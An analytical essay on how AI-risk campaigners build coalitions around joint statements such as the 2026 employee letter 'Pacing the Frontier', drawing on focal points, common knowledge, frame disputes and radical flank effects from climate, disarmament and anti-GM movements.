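In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They signed for very different reasons. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm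 than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

People can also share a concern but want different responses to it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which is about the danger of extinction. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, signed it too. Two months earlier, his institute had asked for a halt in AI training, which none of the three companies agreed to.

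Groups that use the same words may not want the same things. Gage lists several terms that American campaigners use for different purposes. "Safety" can refer to extinction, discrimination or the protection of children, and "democratize AI" can be a call for public ownership or for open-source models free of regulation. Two groups could jointly demand "accountability" without realizing that one wants tests of AI models and the other wants an antitrust case.

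### Breadth against strength

Ten hypothetical groups make demands of different severity, on a scale from 1 (a duty on AI companies to publish safety reports) to 10 (a permanent worldwide ban). The groups stand at 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and each signs any demand within two steps of its own position. A demand at 5 or 6 gets six signatures, and a demand at 9 gets four.

| Strength of demand | Signatures | Strength × signatures | Signatures if strict groups accept anything milder | Strength × signatures |
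| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 9 | 45 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 8 | 48 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 40 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 30 |

Organisers who have drafted a demand at 5 can toughen it to 6 without reducing the number of signers, because they lose the group at 3 but gain the one at 8. A demand tougher than 6 would attract fewer signers, and whether it would still be worth making depends on how much their number affects its influence. The best choice would be 8 if a demand's influence were its strength multiplied by the number of signers, but 6 if the minister ignored any letter with fewer than six names.

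The two-step rule also assumes that strict groups refuse mild demands as firmly as mild groups refuse strict ones. Some strict groups would sign something mild as a first step, and the last two columns show what happens if all of them would. The mildest demand in the table then gets all ten signatures, and the best product moves down from 8 to 6. MIRI's Nate Soares took roughly this attitude to "Pacing the Frontier". He couldn't sign because he doesn't work for an AI company, and he thought the text was far too weak, but he was glad it existed. A strict group might still refuse a weak text for fear that politicians will grant the small request and consider the matter closed.

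Moderating a demand doesn't necessarily prevent strong opposition. In 2024 the sponsors of California's SB 1047 proposed safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblower protections, most of which applied only to very large or expensive models. Several leading AI companies still opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Campaigners who had settled for less, hoping to avoid a fight, faced one anyway, although a demand for a pause would presumably have lost by a wider margin.

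### Vague wording

A drafter can postpone this trade-off by being vague. If a text can mean anything from 4 to 8, each of the ten groups can find a reading within two steps of its position, and all of them sign. The dispute comes when a government has to write a specific rule into law. If officials choose 6, the groups at 2, 3, 9 and 10 will object, leaving six supporters, as many as a precise demand at 6 would have had from the start. If officials choose 4, the four strictest groups will feel cheated.

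Delaying the argument can still help, because the groups may come to trust each other in the meantime, or an accident may persuade the more cautious ones to support stronger restrictions. It can also hurt them, because whoever writes the rule decides when the argument starts, and an opponent would choose the week before a vote.

The most useful vague word in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" was "pace". Zvi thinks the drafters gained signers by choosing "pace" over "pause" or "slowdown", by asking for preparations rather than immediate action, and by not spelling out how bad the outcome could be. An employee could therefore sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that the letter left the pacing mechanisms undefined. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam signed although he didn't know what form the mechanisms should take,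 and he hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

Soares went through the statement clause by clause, looking for such wording. He suspected that "emerging risks" would make readers think of AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while some signers meant machines that escape human control altogether. He proposed saying that society "may need the option to stop" before automated research gets out of control, and argued that the word "may" already allowed for doubt. Zvi preferred that sentence but supported the drafters' choice, because he expected "stop" to lose a lot of signatures.

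Neither of them could test that. The organisers could have shown half of the employees they approached a version with "stop" and compared how many in each half refused, though a leak of both versions would have embarrassed everyone involved.

### Focal points and common knowledge

Groups that can't negotiate every word may still converge on a demand that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go if they had to meet someone in New York that day but had no way to arrange a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central isn't an especially good place to meet, but people chose it because they expected the other person to think of it too. Schelling called such an obvious answer a focal point.

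A complete ban is often a focal point for agreement. Schelling remarked that "no gas" was a simple rule for two armies to keep to in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and when. The Nuclear Freeze was similar, since stopping at present numbers is easier to agree on than a cut of 30 per cent, when others would prefer 20 or 50. The March 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4, then the best-known powerful model. Signers could easily accept this limit because they had all heard of GPT-4, but it soon became outdated as other companies surpassed that model.

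A demand that groups can easily agree on may not be a good one. "No superintelligence" also looks simpler than it is, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A ban on poison gas is easier to apply because soldiers can recognise gas.

Groups that know which demand stands out may still hold back if each fears it will be alone in making it. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explained that public events remove this fear by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose five researchers at an AI company are all worried, but each will speak out only if she is sure that the other four will. If a consultant privately tells each one that all five are worried, she still can't tell whether her colleagues know her opinion, so she may expect them to keep quiet. If the consultant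 instead announces the result at a meeting that all five attend, each can see that the others know it too. Chwe used the same idea to explain why firms pay extra to advertise during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Someone thinking of buying a new type of computer wants to know that many other people have seen the same advertisement.

People who sign a public statement learn each other's opinions, and each also publicly accepts a particular text. The organisers of the May 2023 statement gave common knowledge as one of their aims, and so did those of the October 2025 statement, according to Zvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave common knowledge as his reason for signing "Pacing the Frontier".

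How organisers collect signatures can matter as much as the text. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that how many people join a collective action can depend heavily on how willing a few of them are to go first. In a group of ten researchers, the first might sign whatever happens, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. If they sign in public one after another, all ten end up on the list. If the second researcher instead waits for two names, the list stops at one. An organiser can avoid this by collecting the signatures privately and promising to publish them only if all ten agree, since nobody then has to sign publicly before the others.

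"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it was published, according to a copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later passed 1,300, so publication didn't set off a rush of new signers. Of the first 1,134 signatures, 267 were anonymous. Colleagues can learn from an anonymous signature that somebody at Google agrees with them, but they can't talk to that person or hold them to it.

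The list also made it easier to see how many people hadn't signed. Andrew Trask, whom Zvi quotes, used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The rest weren't necessarily opponents, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people and many others may not have been invited.

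Politicians can use common knowledge too. Da Rui and Fournes compare a cautious politician to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who would look foolish if an empty restaurant turned out badly but would share the blame with the crowd at a full one. One reader of Zvi's post who sometimes talks to policymakers said that letters from credible people give politicians cover to act. Another reader doubted that this letter would work, since employees have far more power over their own managers than over American foreign policy. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, but the employees who signed the letter in 2026 made no threat.

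### Frame disputes in the disarmament movement

Sociologists study these arguments as disputes over frames, the accounts groups give of a problem and its remedy. According to Benford and Snow (2000), much of the term's popularity in sociology comes from Erving Goffman's 1974 book.

Robert Benford had earlier studied such arguments from the inside. For *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993), he took part in the movement in Austin, Texas, during the 1980s, interviewed activists and read what their organisations wrote. He sorted the disputes into three types:

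- Diagnostic disputes are about what is wrong and who caused it. Some Austin groups wanted to talk about the weapons themselves, and others about the deeper causes of the arms race.
- Prognostic disputes are about what to do, for example whether to ask for a freeze or for complete disarmament.
- Disputes over resonance are about presentation. The activists may agree about the problem and the remedy and still argue about which words will win people over.

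Benford found that the disputes used up time, drove some people out and made it harder for groups to work together. But they also helped groups find their own specialities, so activists who disliked one organisation's message could move to another without leaving the movement. The harm a dispute does therefore depends partly on whether the losers can join another group in the movement.

Benford was there to hear the arguments, so his study is good evidence of what people argued about. It can't show how much larger the movement would have been without those arguments, and Austin, a liberal university city, may not have been typical.

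All three types of dispute are easy to find among the AI groups. Pull the Plug wants binding citizens' assemblies while PauseAI wants a pause, so their dispute is prognostic. Soares and Zvi agree that the danger is extreme, and they argued mainly about resonance. Disputes about resonance may be the easiest to settle with evidence, because two groups that want the same thing from the same audience can test both wordings.

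### Four statements about AI

The four best-known joint texts on AI risk differ in strength, and a comparison shows something of what strength costs.

| Text | What the signers wanted | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | What the text left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | None signed | What would happen after the pause |
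| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A global priority on reducing the risk of extinction | All three signed | What anyone should do |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | None signed | Who decides that the conditions hold |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for slowing down if necessary | Anthropic's signed, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company | When and how to use the tools |

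Elon Musk signed the pause letter, which also called for shared safety protocols and independent regulators, according to the blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). The letter gave several reasons for a pause, including propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation. None of the leading companies paused for six months, and in July 2023 Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

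The signers of the 22-word statement of May 2023 agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They asked for no specific action, so OpenAI's Sam Altman could sign it and keep training models without breaking a promise. Six months later, governments at the Bletchley summit acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement probably made it easier for them to say so, although the British government had its own reasons for holding a summit.

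Three years later, some signatories of the extinction statement also signed a more specific request, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, as well as Schulman and the computer scientist Dawn Song.

In October 2025, signers of a public statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes Prince Harry, one of the signers. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, but the companies continued their work. The two conditions allow signers to have very different expectations of how long the prohibition would last. One signer might think that scientists will agree within three years, while researchers who later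 worked out what the prohibition could mean in practice described an international agreement that might last for decades.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared one week after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the attack had shaken even Altman, who said that it might be necessary to "pace the rate of AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signers. OpenAI's endorsement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The text was broad enough for both Jacob Coxon, who issued his warning when he resigned from Anthropic that September, and Sawyer, who wasn't sure that pacing would help, to sign.

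The heads of the companies didn't support either text that asked for a halt, but gave some support to both that didn't. This fits the trade-off between broad support and strong demands, but there are only four cases and the texts differed in other ways. The July 2026 statement was open only to employees of AI companies, and it came out while the hacking was still in the news, so far fewer of them might have signed it a month earlier.

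A weaker statement can still lead to further work. IFP, an American think tank, split the July statement into three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace AI development is a good response. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards automation. It found much more uncertainty about the danger, but still recommended some preparation.

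The number of such texts is becoming a problem. In November 2026, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four recent open letters on AI governance. With four letters instead of one, people who are worried may divide their signatures or wait to see which letter others choose, and a politician can pick the least demanding one.

### Present harms and extinction

The longest-running dispute over what is wrong with AI is between campaigners who concentrate on harms it already does, such as discrimination and surveillance, and those who fear it will kill everyone. The dispute intensified within days of the pause letter. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who replied that its talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from what companies were doing now, including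 exploiting workers, taking data on a mass scale and concentrating power. They wanted regulation that made companies disclose what they build and answer for the results.

Part of the disagreement is about probability, which better messaging won't settle. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20 per cent will find it strange to discuss anything else, which will seem a waste of time to somebody who thinks the risk is science fiction. The two sides also disagree about the AI companies. Critics of the extinction campaigners suspect that warnings of godlike machines make the firms that sell them look impressive, and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Gage says the two camps still compete for regulators' attention and that earlier attacks on the extinction camp's beliefs have left "open wounds".

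The claim about attention is easier to test, and it depends on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose a legislative committee used to hold four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a public alarm about extinction, it holds ten, five of them about present harms. The share given to present harms has fallen from 100 per cent to 50, but the number of hearings about them has risen by one. If the committee only has time for four hearings and divides them equally, present harms get two fewer than before.

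In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make ordinary people less concerned about the harms AI causes now. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm today or as a benefit, then answered questions about their worries. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms. Across the experiments, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

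This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger they read about last. We can infer little from it about the committee in the example, whose members have limited time, or about a foundation with a fixed budget. Present-harms campaigners who have lost a grant or a hearing to the other camp could accept every result in the study and still have a grievance. The participants also read headlines only once, while real campaigns go on for years.

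A group can learn more about wording from a randomised trial than from a poll. In polling that Zvi cites, 64 per cent of people agreed with the October 2025 statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. People may have agreed even more with a different text, and agreeing with a pollster is easier than joining a campaign. In a trial, the group would give similar people one of two leaflets at random and count how many sign up. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people who get a leaflet about extinction sign up, compared with 80 of the 1,000 who get one about jobs. The gap of 3 percentage points is more than two and a half times its standard error of about 1.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The group should also count how many recruits are still active after six months, since the leaflet that recruits more people may recruit less committed ones.

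### One demand or many reasons

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally behind a hedged set of policies and "needs one clear, defensible demand". They describe the pause as a tool and say PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A thousand letters to a legislator show unity if they all make the same demand, but if they make forty different ones, the legislator can't easily tell what would satisfy the writers.

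PauseAI also wants its supporters to give much the same reason for a pause. It asks chapters to keep their message to the risk of catastrophe and to avoid association with general hostility to AI, because it fears that people will dismiss it as anti-technology. It enforces this through the rules of its federation.

The opposite approach is to welcome anyone who wants AI companies restrained, whatever their reasons, as Pull the Plug did in its call to march. Gage describes a growing faction of "AI populists" who treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as real problems and as ways to recruit people to a campaign against concentrated power. If Hoes and Gilardi are right about what most people worry about, organisers who talk only about extinction ignore the concerns of many people who might join.

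In a hypothetical group of 1,000 recruits, half joined mainly because of the risk of extinction and half mainly because of other harms. If the group narrows its message to extinction, 300 of the second half leave and 700 people remain. If it keeps a broad message, all 1,000 stay. The government then offers strict rules on deepfakes and help for workers who lose their jobs, but no pause. The offer satisfies 400 people in the broad group, who leave, so 600 remain. The narrow group loses only 50, because most of its members never cared much about deepfakes, and has 650. The broad message gives the group 300 more members when it needs the government's attention, but 50 fewer after it turns down the offer.

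A group can hold to one demand and let people support it for many reasons. An illustrator who wants to keep her job and a father who fears extinction can both call for a pause. PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside unions and religious organisations, most of which have never called for a pause. Problems arise when recruits join for one reason and discover that the leaders care mostly about another. An organiser who recruits the illustrator with a leaflet about copyright should tell her at the first meeting that the group wants a pause mainly to prevent extinction, and that it would turn down a deal that protected only her drawings.

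## Division of labour and the effect of radical groups on moderate ones

Groups that can't agree on a message may still help each other by doing different jobs. Suppose a policy group and a grassroots group each have ten weeks of staff time before a vote. In a week, each can do either of the tasks in the table.

| Group | Briefings for legislators | Volunteers recruited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy group | 10 | 20 |
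| Grassroots group | 2 | 10 |

If both groups split their time equally between the tasks, they give 60 briefings and recruit 150 volunteers between them. If the grassroots group only recruits and the policy group spends six weeks on briefings and four on recruiting, they still give 60 briefings but recruit 180 volunteers. The policy group is better at both tasks, but it gives up two potential volunteers for each briefing, while the grassroots group gives up five. Economists would say that the policy group has a comparative advantage in briefings and the grassroots group has one in recruiting.

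One organisation with two departments could divide the work the same way, so comparative advantage doesn't explain why a movement needs several organisations. The need to win over different audiences is a better explanation. A conservative legislator may listen to a church that wants tighter rules on AI but ignore the same request from Greenpeace, and Greenpeace couldn't acquire the church's reputation by hiring its staff.

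Some tactics also undermine each other when one group uses both. In Germany, the youth climate movement Fridays for Future mostly announced its demonstrations and got permission for them, while a newer group, Last Generation, blocked roads without warning. If Fridays for Future had also blocked roads, parents would have had less reason to expect its next march to be lawful, and fines for the roadblocks could have used up the money for its marches.

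Moderate and radical groups can lose these advantages if they plan their work together. A minister who learns that moderate lobbyists helped to organise a roadblock will probably stop treating them as separate from the radicals.

### How groups find niches

Competition for supporters can push groups into different work even if nobody plans it. Suppose 600 people would join a group that holds lawful marches, 300 would join one that practises civil disobedience, and groups of the same kind share their supporters equally. Two groups already hold marches and have 300 members each. A third group would get 200 members if it also held marches and 300 if it practised civil disobedience, so it chooses civil disobedience. A fourth would get 200 from marches and only 150 from civil disobedience, so it chooses marches.

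Each new group has found a niche without considering what the movement lacked. If the movement most needed someone to read planning applications, but only 20 people would support that work, no group would take it on. Soule and King found that competition made American protest organisations specialise, but this is only mildly encouraging because groups may specialise in whatever attracts supporters.

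In the British climate movement, Just Stop Oil began its disruptive protests in 2022, while Extinction Rebellion was moving away from such tactics. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) report in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that many small groups like Just Stop Oil got part of their money from one American funder, the Climate Emergency Fund. Newspapers also rewarded disruption with coverage. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil's small actions that month overshadowed it in the press.

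Some activists choose their role in a movement because they have read the theory of how radical groups affect moderate ones. Waging Nonviolence (2023) interviewed 12 members of Just Stop Oil about this effect, which the group already knew about from books such as Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*. Stop AI's founders seem to have chosen their role simply because they wanted to practise civil disobedience and PauseAI US wouldn't allow it.

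### Moyer's four roles

Bill Moyer, an American strategist who had worked in the civil-rights and anti-nuclear movements, thought that a lasting movement needed people in four roles. In their 2026 appeal for PauseAI, da Rui and Fournes apply his roles to the AI groups:

| Role | Work | Their examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizen | Understands the problem and treats concern about it as normal | Science communicators, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
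| Reformer | Briefs politicians and drafts policy | ControlAI and MIRI |
| Change agent | Organises citizens and builds majority support | PauseAI |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the public agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general hostility to AI |

As they describe Moyer's view, a movement tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the rest. They expect most readers to see PauseAI as a rebel because it holds protests, but they say it uses protests to show politicians how many people care. They also think looking like a rebel has become riskier, because parts of the AI industry portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants.

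The table mixes up what groups want and how they behave. MIRI wants to shut down frontier development, which is at least as radical as PauseAI's demand, but it counts as a reformer because it briefs politicians. Stop AI behaves like a rebel, but its main concern is extinction, so it doesn't fit the description of a rebel as a group that builds on general hostility to AI.

Da Rui and Fournes also divide the work by what a global pause would require, and this division is easier to check. They list five conditions: public demand, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a technical plan ready to use, and the ability to act quickly when an opportunity comes. PauseAI works on public demand, political will and the ability to act quickly, and mostly leaves expert agreement and the technical plan to others.

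Fournes claims that "people like Bengio" deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position, and that this hides some of PauseAI's support. That is plausible for Bengio, who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety and needs governments to see him as impartial. He still supports some strong demands, however, and signed both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement. Fournes made the claim while defending PauseAI's reputation to a reader, and it is more flattering to PauseAI than the possibility that some scientists think its arguments are poor.

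A more basic problem with the four roles is that anyone looking back at a successful movement can usually find them. If a movement has ten groups and each falls into one of the roles at random, the chance that they cover all four is 78 per cent, and with 20 groups it is 99 per cent. Most large movements that failed presumably had all four roles too. To show that the roles matter, a researcher would have to classify the groups before knowing which movements won.

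People can also use a role to excuse behaviour they like. One reader of the PauseAI appeal thought Holly Elmore's harsh posts about people who work with AI companies were probably useful, because they confronted those people with an accusation they should consider. Another reader, whom she had criticised, said the posts made it hard to work with her organisation. Both readers could call her a rebel and still disagree about whether she was helping.

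Groups that want donations also have a motive to describe themselves as the group the movement is missing. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI is the only group they know of building a worldwide movement for a pause. A policy group could just as sincerely tell donors that plenty of politicians are willing to act but have no good bill to vote for.

PauseAI could test its claim by taking 40 legislators whom ControlAI has already briefed, getting constituents to write to a random 20 of them, and counting how many in each half then speak in favour of restraint. If the letters made no difference, a lack of public pressure probably wasn't what had held those legislators back.

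### Three ways radicals affect moderates

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effects" for the ways radical groups help or harm the reputation and success of moderate ones. The effect is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines says that outside audiences decide which groups count as radical, based on how legitimate they find each group's aims, language and tactics. A minister may therefore consider PauseAI radical at first, then stop seeing it that way after meeting Stop AI.

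A moderate group can seem more reasonable beside a radical one, an effect known as contrast. Guilt by association has the opposite effect, because people who dislike the radicals come to dislike everyone with a similar cause. An opponent can encourage this by treating the moderates and radicals as one group.

Radicals can also improve the moderates' bargaining position without changing anyone's opinion of either group. Suppose a government rates the harm to itself from conceding to the moderates at 4 and the harm from refusing, through bad publicity, at 2, so it refuses. Radicals then start blocking roads, which adds 3 to the harm from refusing. That brings it to 5, so the government now prefers to concede.

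But this works only if the concession ends the roadblocks. If the radicals carry on, conceding costs the government 7 and refusing still costs 5. Moderates who ask for a deal therefore need reason to think that the radicals will stop, or that most of their supporters will go home. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on groups as different as Hamas and New York Radical Women, argues that weak radical groups are more likely to help, and that strong ones tend to damage the movement's credibility, confuse its message and make it harder for moderates to deny any connection with them.

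### Experiments and surveys

Haines's own evidence came from the American civil-rights movement. NationofChange's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) describes his study, published in 1984, in which he tracked donations to seven major organisations. Donations to the moderate organisations rose as others became more radical, and Haines concluded that white donors had reacted by supporting moderates rather than abandoning the cause. But the famous marches and new civil-rights laws of those years could have raised donations even without the radicals.

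An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only what people read about the radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two such experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and aims the researchers varied at random. They then read about a moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

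The radical tactics were fairly extreme. In the first experiment, activists drenched meat lorries in animal blood and some advocated violence against farmers. In the second, they damaged the property of fossil-fuel companies and threw stones at employees' cars. The radical aims were to end all use of animals for food and to stop burning fossil fuels within a year. The table gives average support for the second, moderate group, which the two experiments measured on different scales.

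| First group's tactics | First group's aims | Support for moderate animal group | Support for moderate climate group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, by about 0.14 of a standard deviation on average, a small effect. Radical aims made no reliable difference. Participants who read about radical tactics also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, as the contrast explanation predicts.

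Radical tactics made the groups that used them less popular. In the animal-rights experiment, they lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. The moderate group gained less when the radicals also had radical aims, only 0.05 points in the first experiment and 2.6 in the second. Those differences may be due to chance, but real radical groups often combine radical tactics with radical aims, so the overall average may slightly overstate how much moderate groups gain.

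The design probably also favours contrast, because participants read about the second group straight after the first. Simpson and colleagues point out that after a longer gap, participants might have remembered only that activists were unpleasant. Participants also heard no politician claim that the two groups were the same.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect during a real campaign. They surveyed 1,415 people just before and just after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

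The link was statistically strong, but the effect was small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in support. The rest may have come from COP27, a United Nations climate conference held at the same time. The protests may not have caused even the 0.02-point rise, because people who followed climate news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both groups. But growing awareness of Just Stop Oil wasn't associated with more support for climate policies, as it might have been if the conference had caused all the changes.

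The longest record comes from Germany. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes in German news media* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate attitudes to Fridays for Future in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. It compared attitudes after coverage of the radical group Last Generation with attitudes after coverage of Fridays for Future itself, so that a general change in attitudes wouldn't be attributed to the radicals.

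After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, as did comments in left-leaning outlets, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared, and greater cumulative coverage of Last Generation was associated with less favourable comments in left-leaning outlets. People who comment on news sites aren't typical readers, but a moderate group might take this as a warning that radicals can improve its standing among sympathisers while damaging it among people it still has to persuade.

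### Evidence of harm

Feinberg and Willer's earlier paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, reports three experiments on animal-rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Participants weren't choosing between a radical group and a moderate one, so both sets of results can be correct. Extreme protest may reduce support for a movement when people see it as a single body, but increase support for its moderate groups when people can tell the groups apart.

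Other studies found that people disliked the protesters without turning against the cause. Waging Nonviolence (2022) reported that support for Just Stop Oil's protests fell to 18.1 per cent over three surveys, but support for the group's policies did not fall. The Week's *Just Stop Oil* describes experiments with the same result among British, American and Polish participants. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that most findings of harm come from laboratory experiments with invented groups, which may capture people's first annoyance better than their eventual opinion.

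The effect varied between two experiments by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reported in *The Radical Flank*. In a British study of 485 participants, about a university's catering, the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In an American study of 455 participants, about fracking, it only lowered support for the radicals.

Radicals might also win sympathy if the government punishes them harshly. In *Radical Climate Movements*, Sprengholz and Meier (2024) tested this by telling 1,132 Germans about either a strict or a lenient official response to Last Generation and asking how much of a possible €100 prize they would donate to the group. Stressing the strict response didn't raise donations, even among people who wanted stronger climate policies.

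Politicians can try to discredit moderates by associating them with radicals, as Britain's energy secretary did in 2023 when he called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour shared Just Stop Oil's demand for a ban on new oil and gas licences. Public support for a ban fell that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues doubt that the protests caused the fall, because only 17 of the 250 people in one of their surveys could say roughly what Just Stop Oil was asking for. Despite this association, Labour won the 2024 election and kept its policy.

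Moderate groups can reasonably expect radicals to have a small effect on their popularity, and they shouldn't assume it will be positive. The effect is less certain for AI groups because many voters have probably never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, whereas about 92 per cent of people in the M25 survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Someone who first hears of both AI groups in the same news item may think of them both as "AI protesters".

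PauseAI could test how Stop AI's blockades affect people's opinion of PauseAI by showing half of a sample a report of a blockade and the other half a report of a lawful Stop AI march, then asking everyone about PauseAI a week later. It would need about 800 people in each half to detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

### European opposition to genetically modified crops

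The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops combined lobbying, pressure on companies and the destruction of property, and it got much of what it wanted. Scientists had altered the genes of these plants directly, for example to make soya survive a weedkiller. Few Europeans had heard of the technology in the mid-1980s, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004, although it never passed a law to stop approvals.

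Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and consumer organisations lobbied for labels and stricter rules for GM crops. In January 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize, although most national governments objected. Austria and Luxembourg banned it anyway, and that April about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM crops. By the end of 1998 the campaigners also had allies in the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which Green parties had joined.

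Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also pressed retailers. American exporters mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, so supermarkets couldn't easily tell shoppers which products contained GM soya. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. Its chairman, Malcolm Walker, was a Greenpeace supporter. A year later Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined several chains from other countries to find GM-free supplies. In April 1999 Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé's British company made similar promises within days of each other.

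Other activists destroyed crops or seed. In January 1998 José Bové and other members of the Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union, spoiled a store of GM maize seed at Nérac. The British group GenetiX Snowball began pulling up plants in public that July and invited others to do the same. A year later Greenpeace activists, including its British director, Lord Melchett, cut down part of a trial field in Norfolk. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage in 2000.

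Greenpeace lobbied governments, bargained with supermarkets and destroyed a crop, all under its own name. This is evidence against the idea that each role needs a separate organisation. Greenpeace may have been able to combine these roles because the public already expected it to break the law occasionally.

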